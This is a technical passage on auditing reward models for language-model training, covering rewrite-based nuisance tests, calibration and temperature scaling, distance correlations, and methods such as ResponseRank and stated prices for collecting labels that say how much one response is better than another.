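An edit test covers only the attributes the auditor thought of. It also can't show whether an attribute is a nuisance. If the designer wants thorough answers, some of the reward for length may reflect the target quantity, which is another reason to write the target down first.

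Editing thousands of responses by hand is slow, so auditors ask a language model to do it, but language models rarely change only one thing. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem with film reviews and an attribute that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. One review that started with a vowel was full of typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and the new version scored −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being asked, so the 2-point difference can't be attributed to the opening letter alone.

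They fix this by having GPT-4o rewrite the new version so that it starts with a vowel again. The auditor then compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites are spelled correctly and score −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero.

The cancellation is easiest to see if each score is the sum of two parts. Let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the contributions of having and lacking the attribute, and let $e$ be the contribution of everything the rewriter might alter by accident. The original scores $a_1 + e_0$, the first rewrite $a_0 + e_1$, and the second rewrite $a_1 + e_2$. The two possible comparisons are

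$$\text{original} - \text{first rewrite} = (a_1 - a_0) + (e_0 - e_1)$$

$$\text{second rewrite} - \text{first rewrite} = (a_1 - a_0) + (e_2 - e_1)$$

In the upper line, $e_0$ comes from a text that didn't go through the rewriter, so the error doesn't average out. In the lower line, both error terms come from the rewriter and cancel on average.

This works if the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and the two parts of the score simply add up. The first assumption may not hold for length, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. Some of the measured effect of length could then come from the facts. The second assumption fails if, for example, the reward model penalises typos more heavily in formal replies than in casual ones. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient for the method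 to work, but don't claim that real rewrites always meet them.

The researchers tested the method in cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In reviews that started with a vowel, they added typos to a growing share of the words. Comparing the average scores of reviews with and without an opening vowel showed a growing penalty for the vowel, and so did the single rewrite. The double rewrite stayed near zero. In another test, they used a classifier trained to detect positive sentiment in place of the reward model, and selected reviews so that longer ones were increasingly positive. Plain averages showed a strong effect of length, the single rewrite drifted below zero, and the double rewrite hardly moved.

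On real reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller estimates than plain averages for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger estimates for sentiment. No independent measurement shows which estimates are right, but the double rewrite did better in the tests with known answers. On ordinary data, plain averages also compare responses to different prompts, so differences in the prompts' offsets affect the result.

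Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60. They recommend deciding whether to measure the effect of adding the attribute to responses that lack it or of removing it from responses that have it, because the two effects can differ substantially. They also suggest comparing the scores of the originals with those of the double rewrites. If the two distributions differ, the rewriter has changed more than the attribute. Only reading the texts reveals rewrites that don't properly change the attribute.

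### Check predicted probabilities against choices

A reward model can pass an edit test for every known nuisance attribute even when all its score gaps are twice as large as they should be. A calibration check can find this error. The auditor takes comparisons that the model did not train on, converts each gap into a predicted probability with the logistic function, and sorts the pairs into bins, such as all pairs predicted at 85% to 95%. In each bin, the average prediction should match the share of pairs in which the person chose the higher-scoring response. A plot of these shares against the average predictions is called a calibration curve. One label per pair is enough, because each bin pools many pairs.

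A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average mismatch across bins, weighted by the number of pairs in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n} \, \big| \text{average prediction in bin } m - \text{share won in bin } m \big|$$

Suppose that in a group of pairs, the higher-scored response is predicted to win 90% of the time but wins only 75%. A 90% prediction corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.90/0.10) = \log 9$, about 2.20, while a 75% win rate corresponds to $\log(0.75/0.25) = \log 3$, about 1.10. Since 9 is the square of 3, the second gap is exactly half the first, so dividing the predicted gap by two makes the prediction for these pairs match their actual win rate.

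This repair is called temperature scaling, and the divisor is the temperature. A single temperature applies to the whole model, so the repair works only if the other bins need the same divisor. If every gap is twice as large as it should be, pairs predicted at 99% should win 91% of the time, and pairs predicted at 75% should win 63%. If the pairs predicted at 99% actually win 97%, that bin needs a divisor of about 1.3 rather than 2, and no single temperature fits every bin. In practice, developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on held-out comparisons and then inspect the curve again.

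Temperature scaling does not change rankings, and in policy training a developer could adjust the KL coefficient instead. Temperature scaling matters most when a developer adds scores from several reward models.

A good calibration curve can hide errors that offset each other. Suppose a model predicts 80% accuracy on equal numbers of medical and poetry pairs. If it gets 95% of the medical pairs and 65% of the poetry pairs right, its pooled accuracy is 80%, and only separate curves for each subject would show the errors. A model can also be well calibrated but tell us almost nothing about the size of differences. If it gives every pair a score gap of 1.10, which predicts about 75% accuracy, and gets 75% of them right, its calibration error is almost zero even though it treats every difference as equally large.

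Calibration tests whether score gaps match the log-odds of a choice, so even perfect calibration in every subject wouldn't show that the gaps measure preference strength. If judges choose a corrected spelling and a corrected drug dose equally often, raising the gap for the dose to reflect its importance would make the calibration worse. The calibration curve also looks the same whether judges share a mild preference or hold opposing views. A developer who wants to measure strength needs a different comparison.

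Calibration also changes when the texts change. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small public reward model on pairs of summaries that people had compared. The prompts and responses were in English, like the training data. The researchers then translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

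| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did far more damage than unfamiliar prompts. LeVine and colleagues also varied the degree of unfamiliarity by inserting, deleting or replacing random words. With a few such changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on clean text. This better calibration is no reason to trust the model on heavily altered text, because a model that cannot distinguish two garbled summaries can predict 50%, be right 50% of the time and have a low calibration error. The researchers add that the original human labels may no longer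 apply to such text.

The study covers one model from 2023, so its percentages may not hold for current systems. But the same pattern could appear in policy training, which gradually changes the responses while the prompts stay much the same. Early in training, the changed responses resemble the mildly altered ones on which the model became overconfident. A temperature fitted before training may therefore be wrong soon after training begins, so a careful developer will refit it on fresh comparisons between the current policy's responses.

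LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, by combining a pair's two scores into one measure of familiarity. By this measure, a pair with translated responses was less familiar than an English pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure depends on the level of the scores, so a change in a prompt's offset could make a familiar prompt look unfamiliar.

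### Compare gaps with known differences

To test whether gaps measure strength, an auditor needs cases where the true differences are known. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure for such cases, the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). Draw two items at random, take the absolute difference between their true values and the absolute difference between their predicted scores, and repeat for many pairs. The PDC is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of differences:

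$$\text{PDC} = \text{Corr}\big(|u(X) - u(X')|,\; |\hat{u}(X) - \hat{u}(X')|\big)$$

Here $u$ is the true value and $\hat{u}$ the predicted score. The three painkiller answers from the first section serve as an example. A gives the right dose, B gives it with a misspelling, and C recommends an overdose. Treating the dollar values as $u$ and the Bradley–Terry scores as $\hat{u}$ gives the following differences.

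| Pair | True difference (dollars) | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 2.95 |
| B and C | 5.00 | 2.94 |
| A and C | 5.10 | 5.89 |

The true differences average 3.40 and deviate from that average by −3.30, 1.60 and 1.70. The gaps average 3.93 and deviate by −0.98, −0.99 and 1.96. The products of the paired deviations add up to 4.98. The squared deviations add up to 16.34 for the true differences and 5.78 for the gaps, and the square root of 16.34 × 5.78 is 9.72. The PDC is therefore 4.98 / 9.72, or 0.51, although the ranking is perfect.

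If the scores had been twice the dollar values plus five, the PDC would be 1, because the measure ignores a common offset and scale. It would also be 1 if every score were the negative of the dollar value, which would rank the overdose first. The PDC uses absolute differences, which discard the order, so it measures only size and has to be read together with accuracy.

Kaufmann and colleagues confirmed the separation on artificial data. The PDC stayed at its maximum when they reversed the direction of some differences but kept their sizes, and it fell steadily when they shuffled the sizes. Calibration error changed in both cases, and also when they only rescaled the true values.

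They treat a PDC clearly above zero as evidence that a model has learned something real about the size of differences, but the painkiller case suggests a stricter standard. The Bradley–Terry scores there are evenly spaced, so they contain only the ranking, yet their PDC is 0.51. This is because A and C lie at the two ends of any correct ranking, which makes their gap the largest both in truth and in prediction. An auditor can compute the PDC of evenly spaced scores in the same order and check whether the model's PDC is higher. For language models, both responses in a pair should also answer the same prompt, because adding one constant to every score leaves the PDC unchanged, but adding a different constant for each prompt can change it.

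True values are available mainly in simulations, or in experiments like that of Razin and colleagues, which treats an existing reward model's scores as the truth. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets generally lack true utilities and propose an approximation for them. An auditor can instead correlate score gaps with a stand-in for preference strength, such as graded ratings, agreement between annotators, or response times. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that these signals are noisy, and that response times are best compared within one annotator because some people are faster than others. Errors in the stand-in also affect the correlation.

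The auditor can also take a correct answer and make copies with one, two and four factual errors of similar seriousness. The gap between the original's score and a copy's should grow with the number of errors, although nobody knows by how much. If the gap stops growing after the first error, the score reflects whether an answer contains errors but not how many.

EPIC and STARC are the best-known related measures from research on idealised decision problems. Each takes two reward functions, removes differences that can't change which behaviour is best, such as an added constant or a common factor, and measures the distance that remains. Unlike the PDC, these measures place a reward function and its negative far apart. Because they compare one reward function with another, a small distance between two learned models shows only that the models agree.

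### Compare scores across prompts

Unlike these tests, a fixed threshold requires comparing scores across different prompts, and the preference labels don't determine how those scores should compare. An auditor can see how serious this problem is by having the starting model write, say, 100 responses to each of ten prompts and scoring them all.

In another invented example, 100 responses to a recipe request score from 2.5 to 3.5, and 100 responses to a tax question score from −4 to 6. A score of 3 beats 50 of the recipe responses and 88 of the tax responses. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, call this share the calibrated reward, so the same raw score has a calibrated reward of 0.50 on the recipe request and 0.88 on the tax question. Formally, it is the probability that a response outscores a fresh response to the same prompt from the starting model, with ties counting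 as half. "Calibrated" here refers to rank within a prompt, not to whether predicted probabilities match observed choices.

Such a mismatch is a warning but doesn't prove a fault. If the starting model writes recipes of nearly equal quality but tax advice that ranges from excellent to harmful, the scores should spread out more on the tax question. Reading the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt helps show whether this is the case. If the highest-scoring recipe is delicious and the lowest-scoring one is inedible, a spread of one point is too small.

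Calibrated rewards also lack a meaningful zero point, because they rank a response against what the starting model tends to write. The best of 100 terrible answers therefore gets almost 1. Balashankar and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting without ties, calibrated rewards for the starting model's responses have the same distribution whatever the reward model. The recipe and tax prompts would then look identical, hiding any real difference in spread.

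A better test for a threshold uses anchor answers. The team that sends drafts scoring below 1 to a human could take ten customer questions and write one reply to each that is just good enough to send. If all ten replies score close to 1, the threshold is reasonable for questions of that kind. If the scores range from −1 to 4, no single threshold will work, even if the model accurately ranks replies to the same question.

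### Train the same model again

If the labels don't determine a quantity, its value may differ each time the model is trained. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. Their related paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), shows the same example of ten diverging scores and describes its ten models as fine-tuned from Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model. The researchers ran the ten models on four sets of response pairs and measured how much the models disagreed on the preferred response's score and on the gap between the two responses' scores. The scores lie on a scale from 1 to 20.

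| Set of pairs | Mean variance of the score | Mean variance of the gap | Gap variance as a share of score variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 56% |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 16% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 28% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 2% |

If the models' errors on the two responses were unrelated and equally large, the variance of the gap would be twice the variance of a score, or about 9.4 on the reasoning pairs. The actual figure is 0.09, so almost all the disagreement there comes from offsets that shift both scores together. Such offsets are expected from the mathematics of preference labels, and they are another reason not to attach meaning to a raw score.

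The gaps are less stable on the chat pairs. Half of those pairs have a gap variance above 1.38 (a standard deviation of about 1.2), so two runs of the same training procedure could easily give gaps of 1 and 3 for the same pair. A developer who treats the gap of 3 as a much stronger preference is mistaking random variation between training runs for a difference in preference.

A small variance can also mislead. If the two reasoning answers in a pair are nearly identical, every model will give a gap near zero, so the variance will be small even if the models disagree about which answer is better. Dividing the standard deviation by the average size of the gap corrects for this. Before calculating either, the auditor should put the models on a common scale, because a model that doubles every gap adds variance without changing the gaps' relative sizes.

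Retraining reveals only the errors that vary from run to run. Ten models trained on labels from hurried readers may all give padding nearly the same inflated reward. Repeating the edit test on several of the retrained models shows whether the padding effect comes from one run or appears in all of them.

### Score answers that are equally correct

A request such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers and no obvious reason to prefer one, so large gaps between their scores are suspect. Malik and colleagues built the Ties section of RewardBench 2 from 102 questions of this kind. A reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, and further credit if the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

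Suppose a reward model scores three correct answers, red, green and violet, at 4.0, 3.5 and 1.5, and a wrong answer, brown, at 1.0. Every correct answer scores higher than brown, so the model passes an accuracy test. But the spread among the correct answers is 2.5, while the margin between violet and brown is only 0.5. A policy trained on these scores gains five times as much reward from replacing violet with red as from replacing brown with violet, and it may end up saying "red" every time. The test for this problem compares the spread with the margin on the same prompt, so the reward model's offset and scale don't affect the result.

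Among the 2025 models that Malik and colleagues list, the one with the highest overall average (84.1) scored 81.2 on Ties. A judge model with a lower average had the best Ties score in their list of top models, 90.6. Doing well on another test did not guarantee a good Ties score, as one small reward model scored 96.6 at recognising on-topic answers but 67.4 on Ties.

Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, scores on Ties varied widely with training. They trained models from the same starting network on two preference datasets. The best model trained on the first dataset scored 62.4, the best trained on the second scored 56.0, and the best trained on both scored 87.6. The effect of longer training depended on the step size. In one series of runs with small steps, the Ties score rose from 51.7 after one pass through the data to 58.2 after three. With steps about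 seven times as large, it fell from 40.3 to 31.1. These differences fit the earlier point that the training run helps set the size of a gap, although single runs can vary by chance.

Ties scores were less closely related to success at picking the best of 16 responses than scores on most other parts of the benchmark were. This is unsurprising because a reward model can pick one correct answer without giving the other correct answers similar scores. Malik and colleagues expect similar scoring of correct answers to matter more in policy training, but their experiments don't isolate its effect. The Ties questions are also short and simple. It is much harder to establish that two long answers are equally good, and a gap between their scores may reflect a real reader preference. An auditor can adapt the test by writing several acceptable answers to each of a set of typical requests from the intended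 use and having a few readers confirm that they see no difference in quality.

Researchers still use RewardBench 2 in 2026, but not always in full. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes Ties among the benchmark's six categories, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits it because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation setting. Anyone comparing published averages should check whether they include Ties, because without it the benchmark tests only which response scores highest.

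## Collecting labels that say how much better

If the gaps between a reward model's scores don't grow with real differences in quality, collecting more choices between responses may not help, because each choice records only which response the annotator preferred. Developers can ask annotators for more than a choice, or use information that the labelling process already produces. Each kind of label measures preference strength only under an assumption about how people behave.

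| Label | Assumption that links it to preference strength |
|---|---|
| Graded preference, such as "slightly better" or "much better" | Annotators mean the same thing by each grade on every prompt |
| Separate rating of each response | Annotators use the scale alike, and every step on it is worth the same amount |
| Agreement among several annotators | More people agree when the difference matters more |
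| Response time | A person decides faster when the difference is larger |
| Price for getting the better response | An extra dollar is worth the same at every price, and people state what they would really pay |
| Choice between a certain response and a gamble | People weigh outcomes by their probabilities |

Choices involving gambles can show how much better one response is than another, without a rating scale. In the painkiller example, an annotator could choose between response B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability $q$ and C otherwise. With the dollar values from the first section (5.10 for A, 5.00 for B and 0 for C), the two options are equally attractive when $q$ is about 98%. With the evenly spaced Bradley–Terry scores, they would be equally attractive at 50%. The probability at which the annotator switches from B to the gamble shows where B lies between C and A.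 Whitfill and Slocum suggest this method for future work.

### Grades and ratings

Annotators for Meta's Llama 2 chat models picked the better of two responses, then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness test pairs marked "significantly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better". Annotators also agreed with each other more often when the two responses were clearly different. The grades therefore carry information, but it may be about how easy a difference is to notice rather than how much it matters.

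In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings and graded preferences for the same responses. Annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, then graded the pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie, a restriction meant to make them look for small differences.

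The raw grades agreed only moderately, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The researchers kept the three most similar grades for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed by more than two points and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, but removing disagreement is bound to raise agreement, so this figure doesn't show how reliably people grade a new pair. The filter also removed pairs that could have taught the model when two responses are about equally good.

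Differences between ratings correlated at 0.90 with the graded preferences. But annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings, so graded preferences show small differences that ratings don't.

Ratings can also supply the zero point that preference labels do not fix. A model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings usually gives scores between 0 and 4, and a 4 means perfectly helpful whatever the prompt. Scores from the team's best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.50 to 2.65 on one benchmark's responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore recommend the ratings model for filtering data by a fixed threshold. Ratings are less suitable for measuring strength. Whitfill and Slocum object that a 5 is not five times as good as a 1 in any meaningful sense.

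### A margin inside the loss or a weight outside it

A grade affects the reward model only if it enters the loss. *Llama 2* subtracts a margin from the gap inside the logistic function, while *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduces a version that multiplies the whole loss by a weight:

$$\text{margin loss} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \text{weighted loss} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and $m$ is the grade as a number, such as 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". Lambert explains that when each response is rated separately, $m$ can be the difference between the two ratings, so ratings of 5 and 2 give $m = 3$.

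Suppose the current gap is 2 on both a weak pair ($m=1$) and a strong pair ($m=3$). "Push" in the table means how strongly a training step widens the gap.

| Loss function | Weak pair: loss | Weak pair: push | Strong pair: loss | Strong pair: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Margin | 0.313 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| Weighted | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.381 | 0.358 |

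If training continues until the push on each pair is 0.119, the margin loss gives gaps of 3 and 5, and the weighted loss gives gaps of 2 and about 3.2. The margin adds the developer's number directly to the gap, so the gap depends on the numbers the developer chose for the words. The weight has the same effect as including the strong pair three times in the dataset. With one label per pair, both losses keep falling as the gap grows, so neither sets a final size for it.

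The two methods differ more when people disagree. Suppose 75 of 100 judges pick A, the other 25 pick B, and all of them say "much better". The weighted loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10, as in ordinary training, because the weight applies equally to both sides. The margin loss is lowest at a gap of 3.70, which would predict that 98% of judges pick A. With a margin, the gap therefore no longer matches the choice rate, and the mismatch would appear as overconfidence in a calibration check. If A's supporters say "much better" and B's supporters say "slightly better", the weighted votes are 225 to 25, and the weighted loss is lowest at a gap of $\log 9$, or 2.20, which is the log-odds of a vote in which stronger opinions count for more.

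The weighted loss also discards judgements that two responses are equally good, because a pair with weight zero drops out of training. Such a judgement is evidence that the gap between their scores should be small. *Tournesol* (2021), which describes a platform where people compare videos on a continuous scale, notes that a rating of exactly zero in a Bradley–Terry loss is likewise equivalent to not contributing.

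Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the losses by training a 70-billion-parameter language model on the same preference data with each one. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the ordinary and margin losses both reached 91.5% and the weighted loss 92.7%. When they started from the model trained on helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0%, only the weighted loss raised the score, to 93.7%. RewardBench measures accuracy, so these results don't show whether the score gaps became better measures of preference strength. The researchers also trained policies directly with versions of the three losses. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the policies scored 52.8 (ordinary), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (weighted), each with an uncertainty of about 3 points.

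Meta has since dropped the margin. In *Llama 2*, it improved accuracy on clearly different pairs but also pushed scores towards the extremes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the removal to diminishing gains after the dataset grew. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) instead set margins from a computed preference strength. The margin alone brought only minor gains on pairs that already differed strongly, but adding margins to all the data helped. Lambert reports that most developers still reduce graded labels to a winner and a loser.

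### When response times reveal a preference

Response times are easy to record, and they can rule out the case in which someone usually chooses A but values B more on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a condition on response times rules this out, without assuming a particular shape for the noise. They assume only that people decide faster when the difference they perceive at that moment is larger.

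Suppose a person faces the same choice many times and picks A with probability $p$, which is above one half. Let $F_A(t)$ be the share of the A choices that took at most $t$ seconds, and $F_B(t)$ the same for the B choices. The person must value A at least as much as B if

$$F_B(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\, F_A(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-p$ shows that the condition requires the person to have chosen A at least as often as B within every time limit. Suppose the person picks A 75 times and B 25 times. If 30 of the A choices and 5 of the B choices took under two seconds, the condition holds at that limit. If the numbers are 10 and 20, it fails, and the many quick choices of B suggest that B is sometimes far better.

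In the proof, quick choices come from large differences, so the condition means that differences above any given size favour A at least as often as B. The average difference then can't favour B. If the condition fails, the analyst can't tell from the times which option the average difference favours, but at least avoids a wrong conclusion.

If the noise is symmetric, the choice rate shows which option is better, and response times can measure how much better. The correct measure is the $(1-p)/p$ percentile of the times for the preferred option, where $p$ is the fraction of the time it is chosen, not the mean or median time. This is the 25th percentile for an option chosen 80% of the time and the 67th for one chosen 60% of the time. The momentary difference in value is more than twice its average exactly as often as it is below zero, so this percentile is the time a person takes when the difference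 is twice its average. A longer time means a weaker preference. If people compare Z with X and Z with Y, these times can show which of X and Y is better even if nobody compared X with Y. If the noise also has the same distribution in every pair, the data can also be used to predict how often people would choose X over Y.

These results require many timed choices on each pair, which preference datasets rarely contain. The assumption about speed is also doubtful for long texts, where people may choose quickly because a difference is obvious rather than important.

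### ResponseRank

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank for data with one choice per pair and a noisy signal of how strong the preference was. The method works in four steps.

1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means the same thing within each group. For response times, a group could contain one annotator's comparisons.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest. For response times, the fastest comes first.
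3. Add an anchor with a fixed value of zero at the bottom of each ranking. Each comparison's value is the chosen score minus the rejected score, so placing it above the anchor means that the chosen response should score higher.
4. Train the network to make these rankings probable under the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by picking the first item, then the second from those left, and so on.

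For a ranking of $k$ comparisons with gaps $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_k$, the probability is

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{e^{\Delta_j} + \dots + e^{\Delta_k} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator is the anchor's term, $e^0$. Suppose an annotator makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, and the network gives them gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5. The three factors are 0.505, 0.506 and 0.622, so the ranking has a probability of 16%. Swapping the first and last gaps lowers the probability to 4%, even though the network still ranks every pair of responses correctly. Training therefore favours larger gaps for faster choices.

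When a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to $\sigma(\Delta_1)$, the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. Developers can therefore mix comparisons that have a strength signal with comparisons that don't. An annotator's ten-minute break during a choice has a limited effect, because only the order of the response times matters.

Ranking gaps from different prompts helps make their sizes comparable. Separate choices between responses make them comparable only if the noise is the same everywhere. Ranking the gaps still doesn't set a zero point for the scores.

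Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with simulated response times. A random network assigned a true value to each item, and a smaller network had to learn these values from 50 comparisons. The comparisons were split into five groups with different response speeds, as if five annotators had made them. The simulated choices were error-free in one setting, followed the Bradley–Terry formula in a second, and came from a drift-diffusion model in a third. In this psychological model, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. The table gives the average Pearson Distance Correlation over 100 trials, with accuracy in brackets. This correlation measures how well predicted differences match the size of true ones.

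| Training method | No errors | Bradley–Terry choices | Drift-diffusion choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.53 (77.7%) | 0.53 (76.9%) | 0.50 (76.3%) |
| ResponseRank | 0.67 (82.1%) | 0.68 (80.8%) | 0.56 (77.7%) |
| ResponseRank without groups | 0.42 (73.3%) | 0.38 (71.0%) | 0.33 (69.9%) |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 0.27 (69.0%) | 0.26 (67.3%) | 0.23 (67.2%) |

ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary training on the full set. The shuffled control shows that the improvement comes from the information in the response times, and that a meaningless signal is much worse than none. Grouping also matters. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the version without groups as slightly better than ordinary training, but the averages they report for it are clearly lower than those for ordinary training in all three settings.

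The language experiment used real strength signals from MultiPref, in which four people labelled each pair. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one randomly chosen label per pair and repeated the experiment 30 times. The strength signal came from response times, the annotator's statement of whether the preference was slight or clear, or agreement among the four annotators. The agreement measure counted a clear preference as one vote and a slight preference as half a vote.

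| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% |
| Agreement | 55.6% |

Real response times did no better than a random order. They had a correlation of only −0.08 with agreement within one annotator's labels, compared with 0.47 with text length. The timer also ran while annotators answered other questions and wrote justifications, so a dataset that timed only the choice might do better. The small gain from stated strength could be due to chance ($p = 0.41$).

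Training with annotator agreement matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed labels from four people. The gain depended on how the method used those labels, because using the four annotators' average opinion as a target probability in the ordinary loss didn't improve the RewardBench 2 score. The agreement signal must also be fairly clean, since shuffling half of its values made the result worse than ordinary training.

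In the control experiment, the researchers trained reward models on 4,000 pairs of behaviour clips from three simulated robots and a highway driving task, then trained policies on them. They again simulated the strength signal, using the exact difference in true reward between the two clips. Without added noise, ResponseRank gave a higher average final reward in three of the four tasks. With only five runs per setting, many differences fell within the margin of error. The experiment suggests that better strength information can help a policy, but the researchers didn't test whether people can supply it.

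### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum argue that alignment needs cardinal feedback, meaning labels that measure how much better one response is than another. They prove that no algorithm given only choices between responses can find the most preferred available model for every possible preference.

In the proof, two models differ on two prompts. For example, the first answers a medical question better, and the second writes a better poem. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the poem. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model.

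The theorem covers the worst case and assumes labels without errors, so it doesn't rule out learning the strength of preferences from the errors people make, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Whitfill and Slocum reject that approach for other reasons, including that people choose a corrected answer equally often whether the correction is trivial or vital.

Their solution is to ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The reward model then learns to match its gap to the stated price $w$:

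$$\text{loss} = (\Delta - w)^2$$

This loss has its minimum at a finite gap, unlike the losses for plain choices. An improvement worth $5 should get a gap 50 times as large as one worth 10 cents. A second theorem shows that if there are enough labels and every dollar is worth the same, maximising the resulting score yields the most preferred model. The score can still have a different offset for each prompt, but this doesn't affect the choice of model.

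Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five annotators. The annotators stated prices that they didn't actually pay, though some instead compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. A policy trained on the prices predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a policy trained on plain choices. A model can therefore learn to predict the prices, but this doesn't prove that they measure true value.

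A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on prices was right in 91.7% and training on choices in 33.3%, with ties counted as right for both. This is the best evidence for the proposal because it tests trade-offs between prompts instead of accuracy on single pairs.

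In full policy training with real prices, training on prices and training on choices favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each case by its price raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on prices thus shifted the policy towards the improvements that annotators valued most. Training on choices did better on differences of style.

### Objections and replies

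One annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". ResponseRank handles this by ranking within one person's labels, and Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation. Both remedies can remove real differences. If one annotator sees only medical errors and another sees only spelling mistakes, dividing by the standard deviation gives both sets of prices the same spread. Whitfill and Slocum cite their theorem that multiplying all prices by the same factor doesn't change which model is preferred, but the theorem doesn't cover using a different factor for each annotator. Developers can limit the damage by assigning prompts to annotators at random.

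People may not know how strongly they prefer something. The moderate agreement on raw grades and the weak result for stated strength both support this concern. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators agreed with each other only about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum reply that prices improved the choice between whole models despite this noise. But the same annotators supplied both the prices and the verdicts on the models, so the test can't detect errors that affect both. Whitfill and Slocum also cite economic studies that found no major difference between stated and actual payments, though people in such studies usually value goods more familiar than a better chatbot answer.

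Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling, but often only slightly, so high agreement doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference. The MultiPref results don't resolve this problem, because the true strengths were unknown and the benchmark mainly tests which response scores higher. Using agreement did improve results on the Ties questions, which also compare the sizes of score gaps, so it may still help prevent arbitrary gaps.

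Annotators estimated that stating a price took 6% to 10% longer than making a plain choice, which is little extra work compared with hiring four people for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum argue that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could get only a tenth as many. They base this on a simulation in which 2,000 training steps with exact strengths beat 14,000 steps with choices. But 2,000 is about a seventh of 14,000, not a tenth, and human labels are far noisier than exact strengths.

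### Choosing a label for the target

If the score only has to show which response is better, annotators only need to pick the better one, and money for extra labels is better spent on careful annotators or more prompts. If the target is the share of people who prefer a response, the developer should collect several choices per pair and record how many people chose each response. Converting those counts into a strength label would mistake how many people prefer a response for how much better it is.

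Prices or comparisons with a fixed reference improvement measure preference strength best, because they let an annotator value a corrected dose far above a corrected spelling even when both choices are obvious. Grades cost less to collect and are adequate if only rough differences matter. If the system will have to choose between safe and risky responses, gambles measure the required quantity most directly, but developers should first check that annotators understand the probabilities.

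Comparing a score with a fixed threshold requires rating each answer separately, on a scale with a written description of each level. Estimating the probability that an answer is correct requires right-or-wrong labels from someone able to check it, and training a value function requires the rewards that actually followed.

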